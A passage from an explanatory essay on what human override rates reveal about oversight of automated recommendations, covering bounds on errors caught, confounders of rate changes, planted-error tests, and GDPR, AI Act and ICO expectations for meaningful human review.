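| 10% | 10% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 11.1% |
| 90% | 80% | 87.5% to 100% | 50% to 100% |

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so their override rate is 3%. If 1% of the prompts should be refused, they could be stopping anywhere from none to all of the bad commands. If 10% should be refused, they are approving at least 70% of the bad commands.

The last row resembles a hospital where most alerts are wrong. Of every 100 alerts, 80 are wrong and doctors override 90, so at least 10 of the overrides must fall on the 20 correct alerts. The hospital can therefore tell, without reviewing any overrides, that its doctors dismiss at least half of the correct alerts.

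This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate that 80% of the alerts were wrong. If 90% were wrong, the doctors might be overriding no good alerts. If the hospital got the 80% figure by having experts judge 200 randomly chosen alerts, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points either way, and the minimum share of good alerts overridden could be anywhere from 31% to 61%.

The limits are sometimes too wide to be useful even when *p* is known exactly. In the Seoul emergency department's sample, doctors overrode 355 of 382 alerts, and the panel judged 354 of the alerts wrong. These totals show only that doctors overrode between 1 and 28 of the 28 correct alerts. The panel had to read the records to find that doctors overrode 15 of them.

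Splitting the override rate by type of case can narrow the limits on how many errors a reviewer could have caught. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 recommendations concern simple cases and contain 10 errors, while the other 500 concern complex cases and contain 90. A reviewer who makes 90 overrides in simple cases and 10 in complex ones has caught at most 10 errors in each group, or 20 of the 100 in total, although the overall override rate of 10% would have allowed for all 100.

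Reviewing a random sample of overrides narrows the limits further. If *v* is the share of overrides that experts judge justified, then:

share of errors caught = *rv*/*p*

If experts examined 50 overrides from each reviewer, they would judge about 40 of the careful reviewer's justified and about 5 of the random reviewer's. The formula then gives the share of errors caught as 80% for the careful reviewer and 10% for the random one. The organisation still needs *p*, so experts must also judge some of the accepted recommendations.

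### Why a rate can change without fatigue

An organisation may be more interested in whether its override rate is rising or falling. If *h* is the share of wrong recommendations that users override and *g* is the share of good ones that they override, the rate is:

*r* = *ph* + (1 − *p*)*g*

The careful reviewer overrides 80% of wrong recommendations (*h*) and 2.2% of correct ones (*g*). If a software update reduces the share of wrong recommendations from 10% to 4%, this reviewer's override rate falls from about 10% to about 5.3%. The reviewer still treats good and bad recommendations exactly as before, though a manager might suspect growing carelessness.

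Other changes can have a similar effect. Each example in the table starts from an override rate of 10%.

| What changes | Example | New rate | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the recommender | Wrong recommendations fall from 10% to 4% | 5.3% | Run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare their errors |
| Mix of cases | Users override 5% of routine and 25% of complex recommendations, and the complex share falls from 25% to 5% | 6% | Calculate a rate for each type of case and combine them in fixed proportions |
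| Staff | Half the staff override 15% and half 5%; newcomers who override 5% replace the first group | 5% | Follow only people who were present throughout |
| Silenced prompts | A user silences 600 of 1,000 prompts, all of which they used to approve | 25% | Count every action, including those that ran without a prompt |
| Counting rule | The software stops counting an alert as overridden if the user follows it within an hour, as happens with 40 of 100 overrides | 6% | Apply both rules to the same months |

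Holding the proportion of each category fixed won't remove every change in the mix of cases, because cases can become harder within a category. People who stay in a job for years may also differ from those who leave, so a trend among those who stay may not apply to everyone.

Changes to the recommender are especially hard to handle. Wang and Baiocchi assume in their trial designs that the algorithm stays the same throughout, but a company may update an AI product several times a year. The company could keep running the old version for a while without showing its output, and record how often the two versions disagree. Experts would need to judge only the disagreements.

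The override rate can stay steady even when reviewers miss many more errors. Suppose the share of wrong recommendations doubles from 10% to 20%, while the careful reviewer tires and catches only 40% of errors instead of 80%. Of 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer now overrides 80 wrong ones and about 18 good ones, an override rate of 9.8%. The rate has hardly changed, but missed errors have risen from 20 to 120.

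Once an organisation has ruled out these other causes, a change in the override rate probably reflects a change in how people respond. To tell fatigue from learning, the organisation would still need to measure the habituation effect and judge people's decisions.

### Signals that add information

Several other measures can distinguish the careful reviewer from the random one. The figures below assume 500 low-risk recommendations with 10 errors, 500 high-risk recommendations with 90 errors, and planted errors that are as hard to spot as real ones.

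| Signal | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Override rate on low-risk recommendations | 3.8% | 10% |
| Override rate on high-risk recommendations | 16.2% | 10% |
| Sampled overrides that experts judge justified | 80% | 10% |
| Planted errors caught | 80% | 10% |

**Case difficulty.** A reviewer who reads the recommendations should override more of them in the kinds of case where the system makes more errors. To test this, an organisation needs to know which kinds of case those are, but it doesn't need experts to judge each reviewer's decisions. The test can mislead if the software displays a confidence score, because a reviewer could override every recommendation with a low score and read nothing else. The test also can't detect whether reviewers overlook kinds of error that the organisation doesn't know about.

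A quick response may come from a careless reviewer or an expert one. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data-protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), advises that no single length of time is ideal. It suggests having reviewers go through the process several times, with artificial data if necessary, to estimate how long a decision takes.

An organisation can compare the estimated time for a proper review with the daily workload. A reviewer who completes 400 cases in seven hours averages 63 seconds per case. If a proper review takes two minutes, they can't be reviewing every case properly. The daily total is harder to fake than individual response times, because a reviewer who knows that the software is timing them could open a case and wait before approving it.

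If reviewers receive similar cases, a large gap between their override rates means at least one of them is making many mistakes. Suppose one reviewer overrides 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and another overrides 200 of the same 1,000. They must disagree on at least 180, and one of them is wrong on each of these, but the rates don't show which one.

Two reviewers with the same override rate may override different recommendations. The careful and random reviewers would override only about 10 of the same recommendations, so they would disagree on about 180. An organisation could detect such disagreement by sending the same 100 cases to both, and experts would have to settle only about 18 of them. But this method misses any error that both reviewers accept, and two inattentive reviewers who approve everything will agree on every case.

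The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, as set out in *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit. These reasons can reveal a faulty rule, for instance if many reviewers report the same missing information. However, a logged reason may not be the real one, as with "will monitor" in the Boston study.

Asking for a reason only after an override also makes accepting the easier choice, so it can lower the override rate that the organisation is trying to monitor. The Dutch document advises training reviewers to justify their decision whether they accept or reject the algorithm's result. An organisation could ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances and overrides, and check those reasons against what the reviewer did next.

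People sometimes accept a recommendation and correct it later, as Ansible Lightspeed's users did when they deleted code suggestions they had accepted. These corrections, like complaints and successful appeals, can expose errors that a reviewer missed, but only if somebody notices the mistake.

Suppose a bank's reviewers wrongly approve 50 loans and wrongly refuse 50. The bank will learn about many of the bad approvals when borrowers fail to repay. But if only a tenth of the wrongly refused applicants complain, it will hear about 5 of the bad refusals. This feedback could lead reviewers to refuse more people without making them more accurate.

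Nkoom (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, proposes a similar approach for AI tools that recommend homes to buyers. Companies would track both how often buyers accept recommendations and how well the homes suit them after a visit. Nkoom also claims that the most reliable quantitative sign of misplaced trust is a high acceptance rate combined with little use of the AI's explanations, but offers no data to support this. Buyers may also skip an explanation because a home obviously meets their requirements.

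Anthropic used planted errors to test 1,053 people once each, but an organisation could run such tests routinely. The Dutch document and the ICO both suggest tests of this kind, which they call "mystery shopping".

Airports have long used threat image projection software, which adds pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of real bags, then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial. This gives screeners regular feedback on detecting threats, which they almost never encounter in real bags. The practice is only loosely comparable to planting errors in automated recommendations, because a screener working without automated advice is searching for a threat rather than deciding whether to trust a machine.

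Frequent tests can also change the behaviour they measure. If one real recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and the organisation plants 20 more errors in every 1,000, reviewers will see about 20 planted errors for each real one. They may become more alert, which is useful while the tests continue. But they may also learn to recognise planted errors by some telltale feature and keep missing real ones. The organisation should vary the planted errors and exclude them from its ordinary override rate.

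Few organisations could plant enough errors to judge individuals reliably. With five planted errors a year, someone who normally catches 80% of errors has only a 33% chance of catching all five, while someone who normally catches 50% has a 19% chance of catching at least four. Fifty planted errors across a team that catches 80% would give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a serious problem in the team but not to rank its members.

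A planted error must also be unable to harm anyone. For example, a hospital could attach a false dose recommendation to an invented patient's record rather than a real patient's, where a doctor might miss it.

The Dutch document also suggests occasionally giving reviewers a case to decide without the algorithm. The organisation can then compare their decisions with what the algorithm would have recommended. Suppose reviewers disagree with the hidden recommendation in 15% of cases, but override only 3% of similar recommendations when they see them. Seeing the recommendation then raises agreement by 12 percentage points. This shows how much the algorithm influences reviewers, but not whether that influence is beneficial.

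### Override rates as evidence of human oversight

In Europe, whether a reviewer influences decisions can matter legally. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can't avoid the restriction by adding a reviewer who approves everything. The EU guidelines that the Dutch document quotes require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

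Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, human oversight of high-risk AI systems must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can override the output and remain aware of automation bias. The article doesn't set a minimum override rate.

The EU's highest court has come close to relying on an acceptance rate. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court ruled in 2023 that a score from the German credit bureau SCHUFA can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court noted a German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. That is effectively an acceptance rate close to 100%, though the court gave no number.

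The ruling concerned how much influence the score had, not whether the refusals were correct. An acceptance rate is more useful for measuring that influence, but it isn't conclusive, because bank staff who assessed every applicant independently might refuse nearly all the same people.

Two Dutch decisions against Uber did not depend on a published override rate. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* describes a 2023 ruling that rejected Uber's argument that humans were involved in its decisions, finding that their reviews were only "a symbolic act". In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced a fine over the automatic deactivation of drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, which Uber has appealed. Neither summary mentions an override rate, and none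 can be calculated where accounts are closed with no human decision.

Dutch regulators also don't accept a reviewer's presence alone as sufficient. In 2025, the country's tax authority reported that humans were involved in using more than three-quarters of its 100-plus tools for selecting cases that need attention. In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told the tax authority to assess whether that involvement was meaningful.

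In the UK, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports that most employers using automated recruitment tools thought their managers were meaningfully involved, but that managers often concentrated on high-scoring applicants and barely looked at low-scoring ones. In the ICO's example, a manager considers the "green" candidates properly but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

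An overall override rate could easily hide a failure to review rejections. Suppose a tool recommends progressing 20 applicants and rejecting 80. If the manager turns down 8 of the 20 and rejects the other 80 without reading their answers, the override rate is 8%. Those 80 people have received no real human consideration, even though the rate might look like evidence of active supervision. The ICO expects meaningful involvement in the decision about every candidate, and it based its findings on how managers reviewed applications, not on an override rate.

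A careful reviewer will accept nearly all automated recommendations if nearly all are right. The ICO's 2019 statement that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation could be misread as a limit on how many they accept. A better test is whether the reviewer has the authority, time and information to reach a different decision, and does so when the recommendation is wrong. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the ICO's updated guidance stresses the first part of this test, including a real ability to challenge the output.

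Override rates could be much stronger evidence if a regulator also knew how often the system was wrong. Suppose a lender's staff override 10 of 10,000 automated refusals, and an independent audit finds that 200 of the refusals were wrong. The staff can't have caught more than 10 of the 200 errors, or 5%. The lender might still argue that its staff read every case, but it could hardly claim that their review was an effective safeguard.

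### Targets and near-zero rates

If a low override rate can look bad to a regulator, managers may be tempted to set a minimum target. But reviewers can meet that target by overriding recommendations at random, as the random reviewer in the earlier example would if the target were 10%.

A target override rate can do harm even if everyone is honest and skilled. Suppose only 1% of recommendations are wrong, but reviewers must override 5%. Out of 1,000 recommendations, a reviewer who catches all 10 errors must still override 40 good ones. A maximum rate can force people to accept bad recommendations. If 80% of a hospital's alerts were wrong and doctors could override no more than half, they would have to follow at least 30 bad alerts out of every 100.

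Monitoring can distort the override rate even without a target. The Dutch document describes staff at Polish public employment services who rarely overrode an algorithm that profiled jobseekers. A handbook told them that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned that "the Ministry will check it". Staff made few corrections partly because they feared having to justify them, so the low rate was poor evidence that they agreed with the algorithm or weren't paying attention.

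Such fear can be a rational response to how an organisation assigns blame. Suppose a clerk expects nine times as much trouble for a mistaken override as for a mistaken acceptance. To minimise expected trouble, the clerk should override only when at least 90% sure that the recommendation is wrong. More training in spotting errors would do little to help this clerk, who may already doubt many of the recommendations they accept.

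Organisations should still pay attention to an override rate close to zero. A reviewer who never overrides the system catches none of its errors, however carefully they read. A zero rate is acceptable only if the system made no errors in the cases they reviewed, or if somebody else catches those errors.

The more cases a reviewer has seen, the more surprising it is if they have made no overrides. Suppose 1% of recommendations are wrong, and a good reviewer overrides 80% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. That reviewer has a 45% chance of making no overrides in 100 cases, but less than a 2% chance in 500. An organisation could therefore treat 100 cases without an override as normal and investigate after 500.

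The investigation should check the recommendations before examining the reviewer. Experts could judge a random sample of those the reviewer accepted. If 1% of accepted recommendations are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no errors, so the organisation may need to sample several hundred cases or plant some errors. It should also ask staff, in confidence, whether overriding takes too long, requires a supervisor's permission or gets people into trouble.

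This approach gives reviewers less reason to make token overrides than a target does, especially if managers make clear that a low rate alone won't count against anyone. A reviewer could still make a few pointless overrides to avoid attention. To discourage this, the organisation can also examine some overrides from people with ordinary rates.
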